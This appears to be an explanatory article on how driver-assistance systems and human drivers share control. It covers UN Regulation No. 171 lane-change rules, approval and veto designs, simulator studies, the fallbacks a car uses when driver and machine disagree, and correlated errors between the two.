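Under Regulation No. 171, a machine that detects no vehicle behind must assume that one is just beyond the range of its sensors. For a confirmed lane change, it must assume that this vehicle is travelling at 10% over the speed limit or at 130 km/h, whichever is lower. A car moving at 20 km/h beside a free-flowing 130 km/h lane therefore needs sensors that reach 173 metres to the rear before it may pull out. The Tsukuba system allowed a lane change unless it had detected a danger. The regulation requires the machine to refuse when its sensors don't reach far enough, which is much closer to a strict logical AND.

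### Approval and veto

A machine that proposes a manoeuvre can either wait for the driver's approval or go ahead unless the driver vetoes it in time. The two designs differ in what happens when the driver doesn't respond.

Inagaki (2016), in *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving*, applies a ten-level scale of automation to cars. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 6.5, it only announces what it is about to do before acting.

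Approval and veto lead to the same manoeuvres if the driver always responds correctly, but they differ when the driver doesn't respond. Let a be the chance that the driver attends to the proposal in time. An attentive driver supports a dangerous action with chance f_h and rejects a required one with chance m_h, while an inattentive driver does nothing. The table gives the results once the machine has made its proposal, using invented values of 80% for a and, as in the earlier example, 1% for f_h and 5% for m_h.

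| | Dangerous manoeuvre goes ahead | Required manoeuvre is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | a × f_h = 0.8% | 1 − a(1 − m_h) = 24% |
| Veto | 1 − a(1 − f_h) = 20.8% | a × m_h = 4% |

If the driver stops paying attention altogether, a car that needs approval makes none of the manoeuvres the machine proposes, while a car that allows a veto makes all of them. A veto therefore provides two-key control only while the driver is paying attention.

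Which error matters more depends on the manoeuvre. Overtaking a lorry is allowed but rarely necessary, so a missed approval usually delays the car by a minute or two. Waiting for an answer is riskier when the lane is about to end. The calculation also makes approval look more reliable than it is, because some drivers say yes without looking.

If the car acts unless the driver vetoes the proposal, a longer veto period gives the driver a better chance to notice a bad one, but the car has to wait out the full period every time, even when the driver agrees at once. If the car needs the driver's approval, it can act as soon as the driver answers, which can take only a second.

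### Overtaking a traffic jam

Muslim, Abe and colleagues compared the two designs in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (2024), published in the journal of the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI). Twenty men and twenty women, aged 22 to 69, used a moving driving simulator at the University of Tsukuba. The simulated car had conditional automation (Level 3) and drove itself at 60 kilometres per hour along a straight two-lane motorway.

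After about five minutes, the car came up behind a queue moving at 20 kilometres per hour and slowed down to match it. In the right-hand lane, cars went past at 60 kilometres per hour, ten seconds apart. What happened next depended on the design:

- In the "follow" design, the car displayed a notice about the congestion and stayed in the queue.
- In the "advice" design, it showed the same notice for four seconds and then recommended that the driver take over and overtake by hand.
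- In the "approval" design, it showed the notice for four seconds and then offered to overtake by itself. It did so if the driver pressed a button within six seconds.
- In the "veto" design, it showed the notice for four seconds and then announced that it would overtake in six seconds. Pressing the button cancelled this.

Drivers could take over by hand at any time in all four designs. Each person drove once with each design, and the experimenters varied the order.

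| Design | Driver overtook by hand | Car overtook | Stayed in the queue | Average time under automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 34 | not available | 6 | 308 s |
| Advice | 37 | not available | 3 | 278 s |
| Approval | 2 | 36 | 2 | 381 s |
| Veto | 9 | 25 | 6 | 354 s |

Fifteen drivers vetoed the automatic overtaking, and nine of them then overtook by hand. These nine wanted to be in the faster lane but did not want the car to control when they moved there.

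Under the approval design, where the car asked for permission, 11 people pressed the button to accept an automatic lane change, but they refused one in the same traffic under the veto design, where the car announced it. Nobody did the opposite. If drivers were equally likely to consent under either design, the chance that all 11 would differ in the same direction would be about 1 in 1,000.

Steering also began significantly sooner after the congestion notice under the approval design than under the veto design, which always had to wait the full six seconds.

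After the drives, participants rated each design from 0 to 10 on how well they understood it, how far they trusted it, whether they would want it in a real car, how much control they felt and how well they could attend to the traffic. Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers trusted and accepted approval more than veto. The ratings support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests, and the drivers' use of the button is better evidence for approval. Drivers trusted the veto design significantly less than the follow and advice designs, but the reported comparisons show no significant difference in trust between veto and approval. For acceptance, the paper explicitly reports that the difference between the two was not significant.

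Their reason for distrusting the veto design is still useful. They reported that six seconds was very little time to decide whether to cancel a lane change while faster cars were passing.

Drivers were significantly more willing to use the follow and advice designs in a real car than either of the designs that could overtake. Muslim and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a critical lane-change decision. That explanation fits the drivers' behaviour poorly, because 34 of the 40 chose to change lanes by hand with one of the preferred designs and 37 did with the other. Perhaps drivers prefer making a lane change themselves to judging one that a machine is about to make.

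The experiment does not measure how many dangerous lane changes either design would prevent, because the machine never proposed one that it should not have. Nobody crashed, but the gaps were tight, especially when the car overtook by itself. A driver who presses "approve" agrees to overtake, but the machine still picks the gap. The average headway to a car in the next lane was 0.47 seconds under approval and 0.55 under veto, compared with 0.83 under advice, 1.12 under follow and a recommended 3 seconds. For a car pulling out at 20 kilometres per hour in front of one approaching at 60, the gap formula in Regulation No. 171 gives about 31 metres, which the approaching car covers in 1.8 seconds.

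### Three kinds of manoeuvre and one responsible driver

Regulation No. 171 sorts manoeuvres by what the driver has to do before they start.

| Kind of manoeuvre | What the driver does | What happens if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands it without a request from the machine | No manoeuvre |
| Driver-confirmed | Acknowledges the machine's intention | No manoeuvre |
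| System-initiated | Receives enough notice to react | The manoeuvre goes ahead |

Driver-initiated manoeuvres have the longest history. Since 2018, an older steering regulation, No. 79, has had provisions for automated lane changes that the driver starts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These lane changes need both keys, because the machine may carry out the driver's command only when this is safe. Driver-confirmed manoeuvres also need both keys, while the driver can veto system-initiated ones.

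The driver is responsible in all three, but the requirement to follow traffic law differs. Manufacturers must design the machine to follow national traffic rules when it initiates a manoeuvre, but it need not ensure that a manoeuvre is legal when it is only assisting with one the driver initiated. UNECE concedes that cars may not fully comply with the rules in confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres, because those rules vary so much between countries, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for this.

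A driver who failed to object carries the same responsibility as one who looked, judged the gap and said yes. The regulation governs vehicle approval and is not intended to set requirements for drivers, so national law determines who is at fault after a crash.

The regulation also requires the driver's agreement in some situations that involve no lane change. If automatic emergency braking has brought the car to a standstill, the machine may not set off again without input from the driver. This applies the two-key rule to moving off when a mistaken start could do the most harm. When the speed limit changes, a manufacturer may let the driver accept or reject the new maximum speed before it applies, but doesn't have to.

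### How later versions relaxed the need for confirmation

The original version of Regulation No. 171 came into force on 22 September 2024. It included a category for system-initiated manoeuvres but left the paragraph for their specific requirements empty. A later supplement removed the references to these manoeuvres from that version so that nobody would mistake them for permission, and all 41 parties present voted for the supplement, as GlobalAutoRegs records.

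UNECE filled the gap with a "series of amendments", in effect a new edition of the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the proposal for this 01 series was meant to let the system initiate manoeuvres and skip the usual requests to put hands on the wheel. No party objected within the six months allowed, and the series became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

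UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish edition of the amended text, attaches several conditions to a manoeuvre that the driver has not confirmed:

- The car must be on a motorway and must still be requiring the driver's hands on the wheel.
- The driver must have enough time to reject the manoeuvre, and an easy way of doing so. After a rejection, the machine may not try the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.
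- The car must not have had to tell the driver to look at the road in the previous seven seconds.
- The car must have detected that the driver looked in the right direction for the manoeuvre shortly before it starts.

The last condition makes this stricter than the veto in the JARI experiment. Silence counts as agreement only if the driver has glanced in the right direction, so a driver staring at a phone blocks the lane change without pressing anything. In the calculation for approval and veto, some of the inattentive drivers would stop proposals instead of letting every one through. A glance is evidence of some attention, though it does not prove that the driver judged the gap.

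The same gaze check now applies to driver-confirmed manoeuvres. It would have mattered in the simulator, where 11 of the 36 drivers who approved the overtaking had not looked in the mirror. The amended text does not specify how long the driver must look. Its general minimum for counting a driver as visually re-engaged is 200 milliseconds, whereas everyone who changed lanes by hand in the experiment checked the mirror for at least two seconds.

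When UNECE added this condition, it also weakened the final machine check for confirmed manoeuvres. In the original version, the machine "shall not" start a confirmed manoeuvre unless all the conditions hold. The 01 series only requires the machine to aim not to do so, wording that the regulation reserves for requirements that may not always be achievable. The prohibition is still absolute for system-initiated manoeuvres.

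A less conspicuous change concerns braking. Under the original version, if the driver braked harder than the machine, the machine could not resume control of the speed until the driver took a separate action. The 01 series lets it resume without that action, and accelerate gently back to its maximum speed, if the driver's braking reduced the car's speed by no more than 30 kilometres per hour in two seconds. That limit is an average deceleration of 4.2 metres per second squared, harder than most everyday braking, so after most braking the car no longer needs the driver's agreement to speed up again.

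Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in November 2025 that BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation.

The 02 series extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and to periods when the car does not ask for hands on the wheel, according to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that these manoeuvres are allowed hands-off on motorways and hands-on on all types of road, including city streets.

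| Version | Status in early December 2026 | Manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since September 2024 | None |
| 01 series | In force since September 2025 | On motorways, hands on the wheel |
| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | On motorways, hands off the wheel; on all other roads, hands on the wheel |

The rules initially required the driver to confirm every manoeuvre the machine proposed. Within two years, they allowed the car to overtake on a motorway without the driver confirming or holding the wheel.

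### Norway's objection and the state of the rules

The UN working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) debated the draft 02 series in January 2026. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), he thought more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these assistance systems too close to automated driving systems.

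His concern is the line between Level 2 and Level 3. An automated driving system may allow the driver to stop watching the road, because it can handle every situation reasonably expected where it is meant to operate. A driver assistance system under Regulation No. 171 does not have to meet that standard, so the driver must watch the road to make up for what it can't handle. If the car also chooses its own manoeuvres and carries them out while the driver's hands are off the wheel, it seems to the driver like an automated driving system, but the driver is still responsible for whatever it misses.

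China's representative asked why the regulation changed so often and whether there was evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the one before. The reply did not include the evidence the two countries had asked about. GRVA's chair reminded the meeting that any regulation of this kind was expected to improve safety, and invited all delegations to send data. The working party then adopted the draft.

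Those data are still sparse. In the introduction to the 01 series, UNECE acknowledges that it based the regulation on information from a limited number of vehicles, and provides for continuous review as manufacturers report on cars in use. Comparing crash rates for confirmed and unconfirmed lane changes, on the same roads and in similar cars, would come closest to answering the points raised by China and Norway.

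The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) made a broader objection the same month. It argues that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, yet the human "remains 100% legally responsible". It adds that eye tracking cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else, a limitation acknowledged in the regulation itself.

Under the approval and veto formulas, falling attention would matter much more with a veto. If the chance that the driver attends to a proposal drops from 80% to 50%, the share of dangerous proposals let through rises from 20.8% to 50.5% with a plain veto, but falls from 0.8% to 0.5% with approval. The regulation's gaze check should keep the real veto figure lower, but how much lower depends on how often drivers look without taking anything in. ETSC's objection is strongest for those drivers, because the car detects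 a glance and goes ahead.

In May 2026 the working party discussed "highway-like" roads, which have separated carriageways but do not ban pedestrians and cyclists. A draft supplement to the 01 series, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would have let cars drive hands-off on these roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour. Norway's expert asked what the safety benefit would be. China's expert objected that the category did not fit China's road classification. The French expert noted that the idea was meant only for the 02 series. The working party amended the draft and sent it for a vote in November.

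The committee of countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations still adopted the 02 series at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). At the same session it adopted a separate regulation for automated driving systems, which gives carmakers another route to approval if they want the machine to decide without a supervising driver.

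After an amendment is adopted, the UN notifies the parties, which have six months to object, and the amendment takes effect unless a blocking minority does so (European Commission, 2025). For the 02 series, those six months cannot end before late December 2026. Until then, a car approved under Regulation No. 171 may start a manoeuvre without the driver's confirmation only on a motorway and while it requires the driver's hands on the wheel.

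## Deadlock: what the car does while the two disagree

A car keeps moving while its driver and machine disagree, so it needs a fallback rule for what to do in the meantime. At speed, the obvious rule, to keep carrying out the last command both supported, can be worse than following either one's current command.

Suppose a car is about to enter a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 100 kilometres per hour, and driver and machine disagree about how far to turn the wheel. The car keeps the last agreed steering angle, which is straight ahead. If it is 1.8 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, it has 85 centimetres to spare on each side and crosses the line after about a second. Keeping the last agreed pedal command can be just as bad. If that command was to hold 100 kilometres per hour, the car reaches a stationary queue 100 metres ahead in 3.6 seconds without slowing.

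Staying in a lane takes continuous steering, and the fallback determines whether the driver or the machine supplies it until the two agree.

### Five fallbacks

| Fallback | Safe, for example, when | Can kill when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold lane and speed | The dispute is about overtaking and the road ahead is clear | Traffic ahead has stopped |
| Driver wins | The driver has seen an obstacle that the machine missed | The driver steers towards a car in the blind spot |
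| Machine wins | The driver has not seen a car in the next lane | Only a swerve will avoid an obstacle, and the machine blocks it |
| Slow down in lane | There is room to stop and nobody close behind | The car stops on a level crossing or in front of fast traffic |
| Time limit, then a default | The dispute can wait a few seconds | The collision comes before the limit, or the default is wrong |

When one party refuses a lane change, staying in the lane usually works well, because the driver loses only a chance to overtake. Staying in the lane is much safer if either party can still brake without the other's agreement.

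Letting the driver win has the longest tradition. Inagaki reports that Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a joint government and industry programme, adopted the guideline that the driver should be able to override an assistance system while it is acting. Many emergency brakes work this way. A Toyota manual for the Tundra pickup warns that the system may interpret strong pressure on the accelerator or a turn of the steering wheel as evasive action and not brake. According to Honda's *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)*, automatic braking continues if the driver presses the accelerator partway, but a full press cancels it.

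How safe it is for the car to slow down in its lane depends on how hard it brakes. At a gentle 2 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour takes 14 seconds and 193 metres to stop. Drivers behind have time to respond, but the car would hit an obstacle 50 metres ahead at 86 kilometres per hour. Harder braking would reduce the speed of that collision or prevent it, but would give drivers behind less time to respond.

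A time limit needs a default that keeps the car under control. Inagaki's *レベル 3 の自動運転* (2018), a text on Level 3 automation, describes a system without one, in which the machine issues a takeover request and switches off after a set time, on the assumption that the driver has responded. If the driver did not notice the request or is still working out what to do, nobody controls the car. The time limit also adds to any delay from the filters that ignore brief disagreements.

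### The tanker

Inagaki's tanker example is a deadlock with little time to resolve it. The driver tries to swerve right to avoid a tanker that has braked suddenly, and the machine blocks the swerve because another car is coming up from behind in the right lane.

In an example with invented figures, the car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) when the driver reacts, and the tanker is stationary 35 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 39 metres to stop, so it hits the tanker at 29 kilometres per hour. If the driver only steers, and the machine cancels the steering without braking, the car hits the tanker at 90 kilometres per hour, 1.4 seconds after the driver reacts. To swerve past, the car would have to move about 2.2 metres sideways in that time. This takes a sideways acceleration of about 2.2 metres per second squared, which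 a dry road easily allows.

Whether the swerve is a good idea depends on where the other car is. If it is alongside, the swerve causes a second collision. If it is further back, the gap can be large enough for an emergency swerve around a lorry even when it is too small for routine overtaking. Suppose the other car is 20 metres behind and 5 metres per second faster. The gap formula in UN Regulation No. 171 requires 31 metres, so a machine applying it would block the swerve. Most of those 31 metres are a safety margin of one second's travel. If the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by only about 12 metres, and the cars do not touch as long as the swerving driver keeps up speed.

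In Inagaki's description of the deadlock, the car heads straight for the tanker although the driver is steering away from it. The driver doesn't know why, turns the wheel harder, and may hit the tanker while still trying to avoid it. If the car stiffened the wheel instead of blocking it, the same effort would get the car out of the lane.

The machine cannot resolve the disagreement by inferring the driver's intent. Inagaki explains that a driver who steers towards an approaching car may not have noticed it, may have judged it far enough away, or may have decided that swerving is the only way out. The wheel moves the same way in all three cases. He therefore considers soft protection the safer choice for lane changes, while accepting that it will not prevent a crash when the driver is mistaken.

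But the machine can also use its forward sensors to check whether the car still has room to stop. If it does, the machine can reasonably block the swerve and brake. If it doesn't, the machine could compare the likely collision ahead with the likely collision to the side, and block the swerve only if the collision to the side would be worse. This needs good estimates of both collisions within a few tenths of a second, and it fails if the machine has not detected the tanker. Even a machine that always blocks the swerve should brake at the same time, since braking alone reduces the impact speed in the example from 90 to 29 kilometres per hour.

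### Drivers who steer during an emergency manoeuvre

Researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute and the country's carmakers' association have used a driving simulator to test conflicts of this kind in cars with Level 3 automation. UN Regulation No. 157 requires such a car to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not avoid it. The driver, who until then had no duty to watch the road, may grab the wheel during the manoeuvre.

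Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka (2022), in *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles*, studied a car that suspended its emergency manoeuvre when the driver intervened. Intervening lowered the risk of collision when the next lane was empty and raised it when there were vehicles in that lane. They conclude that it is sometimes better to inhibit the driver's intervention, for instance when the driver steers towards a vehicle alongside.

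The added risk comes from drivers who steer into the next lane and hit a car there, and from drivers whose steering ends the automatic braking, so they hit the obstacle ahead at a higher speed. A designer can remove the second risk by letting the driver steer while the car keeps braking.

*Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)* (2023) found that many drivers also intervened in automatic evasive steering. Their interventions tended to increase the risk when the sideways control force was particularly high. This is probably because a car in mid-swerve has little grip to spare, so a sudden correction has a large effect.

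Regulation No. 157 already lets the machine refuse the driver in some situations. The machine may stay in control until an imminent risk has passed, and it may reduce or suppress a driver's input that would itself create an imminent risk of collision. This hard protection applies only when a wrong input would do the most damage.

### How drivers judged having their steering cancelled

Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka (2024), in *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre*, tested how people feel about such a refusal. Each of the 42 participants, employees of the institute aged 21 to 60, rode in a simulated Level 3 car at 100 kilometres per hour, two seconds behind another car, on a motorway with two lanes in their direction. The car ahead then hit a crashed vehicle and stopped abruptly.

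The machine detected this after 0.3 seconds and braked at up to 9 metres per second squared. The car did not quite stop in time, and about three seconds later it hit the car in front at 23 kilometres per hour. If the driver tried to steer, a motor turned the wheel back to the centre with a torque of up to 15 newton metres. To resist the full torque, a driver would have to apply about 79 newtons, the weight of 8 kilograms, at the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel.

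For half the participants, the next lane was full of traffic, with one car only 5.3 metres behind to the right, so steering would have caused a second crash. For the other half, the lane was empty and steering would have avoided the crash. The machine cancelled the steering in both cases.

| | Traffic in the next lane | Next lane empty |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 21 |
| Tried to steer | 8 | 10 |
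| Satisfied, at least slightly | 4 of 8 | 1 of 10 |
| Would accept the refusal if it served to prevent a worse crash | 6 of 8 | 6 of 10 |

Seven of the ten who had an empty lane beside them were dissatisfied. They mostly complained that the car had crashed or that they had wanted to escape to the right. The difference in satisfaction is in the expected direction, but with 18 people it could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12, Fisher's exact test). The researchers questioned only those who had steered, and all participants worked at a car research institute.

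The comments are more informative than the counts. Several people worried that the machine might have missed something and said better technology would change their minds. One feared dying without being allowed to make the last decision. Another could accept being killed by their own mistake, but not the car killing someone else while refusing their input. One wanted the machine to work out which collision would do less harm and decide on that basis, a direction Kuriyama and colleagues also suggest.

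Such conflicts can arise without an emergency. In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) studied expert participants on simulated city streets. They warn that people may override a Level 3 car on their own judgement, without a request from the car, and that this could make automated driving less safe.

### When the driver holds the wheel still

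A driver can also cause a deadlock just by holding on to the wheel. In *A Study of the Effectiveness of Collision evasive lateral manoeuvre systems*, Suzuki, Wakasugi and colleagues (2024) tested two designs for a system that steers round obstacles in a simulator. Drivers avoided more collisions with the systems than without them, but each design failed in a different way.

In one design, the machine started the swerve by itself, and several trials ended in a collision because the driver restrained the steering wheel. In the other, which was closer to two-key control, the machine helped only after the driver began steering. In some trials, the driver's movement did not trigger the assistance in time.

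The first failure resembles the one in Bhardwaj and colleagues' obstacle experiment, where drivers resisted a swerve because the road looked empty to them. A firm grip may be a deliberate refusal or the reflex of someone whose steering wheel has suddenly moved, and the torque sensor gives the same reading for both. If the car used steer-by-wire to turn the road wheels regardless of the grip, it would rescue the startled driver but also overrule one who had seen a cyclist in the path the machine had chosen.

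### A car that will not move off

At low speed, a deadlock usually only delays the car, for instance when dirt covers a sensor or when the driver is reading a message at a green light and has not confirmed the start.

A level crossing is the exception. NHTSA advises drivers never to stop on the tracks and to keep moving once they have entered a crossing, since a train at 55 miles per hour takes a mile or more to stop. If a car is trapped between closed gates, a spokesman for the motoring organisation AAA quoted in HeraldNet's *What to do if stuck on train tracks* recommends breaking through the gate. From the machine's inputs, this resembles a pedal error: a stationary car, an obstacle directly in front and a sudden hard press on the accelerator.

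Inagaki defends hard protection against pedal errors by arguing that the machine can be sure of the driver's intention. Nobody in a car park means to accelerate into a wall, so a driver who starts to do so must have pressed the pedal by mistake. This example depends on the machine recognising that the car is in a car park. The same inference is wrong on a railway line, where a designer could use a map to relax the protection.

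How much the machine restricts acceleration also matters. Suppose the car needs to travel 10 metres to clear the tracks. This takes 2.2 seconds at 4 metres per second squared and 3.5 seconds at 1.6, which is roughly what a car that barely passes the standstill test in UN Regulation No. 175 might manage. Limiting acceleration therefore delays the car by little more than a second, while blocking it completely leaves the car on the tracks.

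Honda's *About Low Speed Braking Control* covers a deadlock at a railway crossing. The system uses sonar to detect obstacles, and can cut the power or apply the brakes. If it does so between two crossing gates, the driver should press the brake pedal to deactivate it and then drive on. This is a clever test of intention, because a driver who can find the brake is not confusing the pedals. But the driver has to know this procedure from the manual, and has to brake before driving on while a train approaches.

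In April 2026 Joshua Brown, a Tesla owner in Texas, described an incident that shows how both kinds of error can arise at one railroad crossing. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026), he was waiting at a lowered arm with a train in sight when the car, under Tesla's supervised automation, set off by itself and drove through the arm. He escaped by pressing the accelerator hard. If the car had needed his agreement to move off, it would have stayed behind the gate. But if he had needed the car's agreement to accelerate once it was on the tracks, he could have been killed.

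### Ways out, and what they cost

Every way out of a deadlock lets one party act without the other in some cases. The cost depends on who uses it. Let q be the share of drivers who get past the machine's refusal when they are right, and p the share who do so when they are wrong. In the notation of the earlier formulas,

P(dangerous command) = f_h × (f_m + (1 − f_m) × p)

P(missed action) = m_h + (1 − m_h) × m_m × (1 − q)

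If p and q are both 0, this is strict two-key control, and if both are 1, the driver decides alone. With the earlier example's error rates and invented values of 70% for q and 30% for p, the override reduces missed actions from 1,450 to 785 per 10,000 but raises dangerous commands from 2 to 31. A good override should therefore be easy for drivers to use when they are right, but seldom used when they are wrong.

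Pushing harder on the steering wheel is quick and needs no instruction, but it poorly distinguishes drivers who are right from drivers who are wrong, because both push equally hard when they are sure. In the month-long Tsukuba study, drivers who were sure of a wrong decision overcame the wheel's stiffest setting and steered into the path of a fast car.

Pressing the accelerator hard can even be a sign of driver error. A full press cancels Honda's emergency braking. But when the car is stationary or moving at up to about 10 kilometres per hour, a firm press towards an obstacle makes it withhold power, according to Honda's *Collision Mitigation Throttle Control*. A driver in a hurry is unlikely to remember that the effect of pressing hard depends on the car's speed.

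Repeating the input works better for the pedals. A driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake tends to keep pressing, so releasing it and pressing again is some evidence of intent. Doing so takes perhaps a second, which is acceptable in a car park but too long behind a tanker. Once drivers learn that a second press always works, they will also press twice out of habit, so the repeat becomes weaker evidence of intent and p rises towards 1.

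A time limit gives control to one party after a few seconds, regardless of which is right. If the driver gets control, the machine can only delay a mistake the driver persists in. If the machine gets control, the driver can block its plan only until the limit expires. A short limit weakens the requirement that both agree in almost every dispute, and a long one resolves the deadlock too late in an emergency.

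Drivers who find no acceptable way to resolve a disagreement may switch the system off. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, a study by the Australasian car safety programme ANCAP, responds to complaints about cars that seemed to take over the steering or corrected it too strongly. Many of the drivers who complained had switched the system off. Doing so ends the immediate disagreement, but it also leaves the driver holding the only key in all later ones.

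The remaining option is to have the disagreement earlier, while the car can still wait for an answer. *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a US Department of Transportation summary, describes a display that continuously shows where the automated car is about to go. A driver who sees that the path leads into an obstacle can intervene without waiting to see whether the car avoids it. In a simulator study with 48 participants, the display reduced collisions by 56% to 90%.

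The steering wheel can carry the same information. In *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020) argue that no algorithm will match every driver in every condition, so some disagreement will always remain. They recommend haptic shared control, so that the driver feels a disagreement while it is small and can correct it.

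Shared control, however, gives up the machine's key, because the driver can act without the machine's agreement at any moment. Advance approval keeps both keys, but the earlier the driver gives it, the more it resembles a general permission. If a driver agrees at the start of the journey that the car may swerve whenever it must, the driver has approved every swerve before seeing any hazard, and the machine alone determines when to swerve.

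## Errors that the driver and the machine make together

Low sun can hide a stopped car from the driver's eyes and from the machine's camera at the same moment. If neither detects the danger, both support driving on and two-key control blocks nothing. The formulas for independent errors treat such common-mode errors as coincidences. They multiply f_h and f_m, the chances that the driver and the machine each support a dangerous action. If the two tend to err on the same occasions, the product needs a second term:

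P(both wrong) = f_h f_m + ρ√(f_h(1 − f_h) f_m(1 − f_m))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are independent and positive if one error makes the other more likely. In the earlier example, the driver supports 1% of dangerous actions and the machine 2%. If ρ is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.003, which is about 15 times the 0.0002 expected if the errors were independent.

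The formula works for missed actions too, with the miss rates m_h and m_m in place of f_h and f_m.

| Errors per 10,000 occasions | Independent | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-key control: dangerous commands | 2 | 30 |
| Two-key control: missed actions | 1,450 | 1,319 |
| Either-key rule: dangerous commands | 298 | 270 |
| Either-key rule: missed actions | 50 | 181 |

When the driver's and the machine's errors are correlated, each rule mainly loses protection against the kind of error it prevents best. The other kind becomes slightly less common. Under two-key control, for example, an action that both wrongly block is still only one missed action.

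At this correlation, the machine's key still stops 70 of the 100 dangerous commands that a driver alone would give per 10,000 occasions, compared with 98 if the errors were independent. At a ρ of about 0.70, the highest that these two error rates allow, the machine would support every dangerous command the driver gives and would stop none.

### Why separate development does not make errors independent

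Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and comparing the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the versions would still fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on case x. Two programs written without any contact both fail on that case with chance θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, this gives

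P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, which is implausible for any real task. One program's failure is evidence that the case is hard, and the other program is more likely to fail on a hard case.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, which may find different cases hard. The variance then becomes a covariance:

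P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

This version suits a driver and a machine because some things are difficult for one but not the other. In the following invented example, the action would be dangerous on every occasion, and the driver and the machine make errors independently within each row.

| | Share of occasions | Driver wrong | Machine wrong | Both wrong |
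|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Everything else | 99% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.007% |
| All occasions | 100% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.31% |

The overall error rates are again 1% and 2%, and the joint rate is again about 15 times what it would be if the errors were independent. Nearly all the joint errors occur in the 1% of occasions with low sun. The correlation is about 0.2 over all occasions but zero within low sun and zero within everything else, so engineers who tested the car only on overcast days would conclude that the errors were independent. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how failures coincide.

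The covariance can also be negative, which means that the driver and the machine fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. A car in the blind spot is hard for the driver to see but easy for a sensor in the rear bumper to detect. A police officer waving traffic through a red light may be easy for the driver to understand but hard for the machine. If most hard cases were like these, multiplying the two error rates would overstate the danger. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that no one could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the two fail together.

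### Twenty-seven programs and two image classifiers

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and the experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more.

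The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas a model of independent failures implies about 126. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many people would make some of the shared mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Attending the same university did not explain the shared mistakes, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities.

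Groups of three versions deciding by majority were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, according to Littlewood and colleagues, although some groups did worse than some single versions. The versions were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would apply to other applications.

The errors of neural networks trained on the same data can coincide much more. In the image-classification part of *Arguing Machines*, Fridman and colleagues compared two networks on 50,000 photographs. One gave a wrong first answer on 25.2% of them and the other on 29.0%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7.3% of the photographs, whether or not their answers matched. They gave the same wrong first answer on 10.7%. The published error and disagreement rates imply that both were wrong on 20.2%, including cases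 where their answers differed, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.65.

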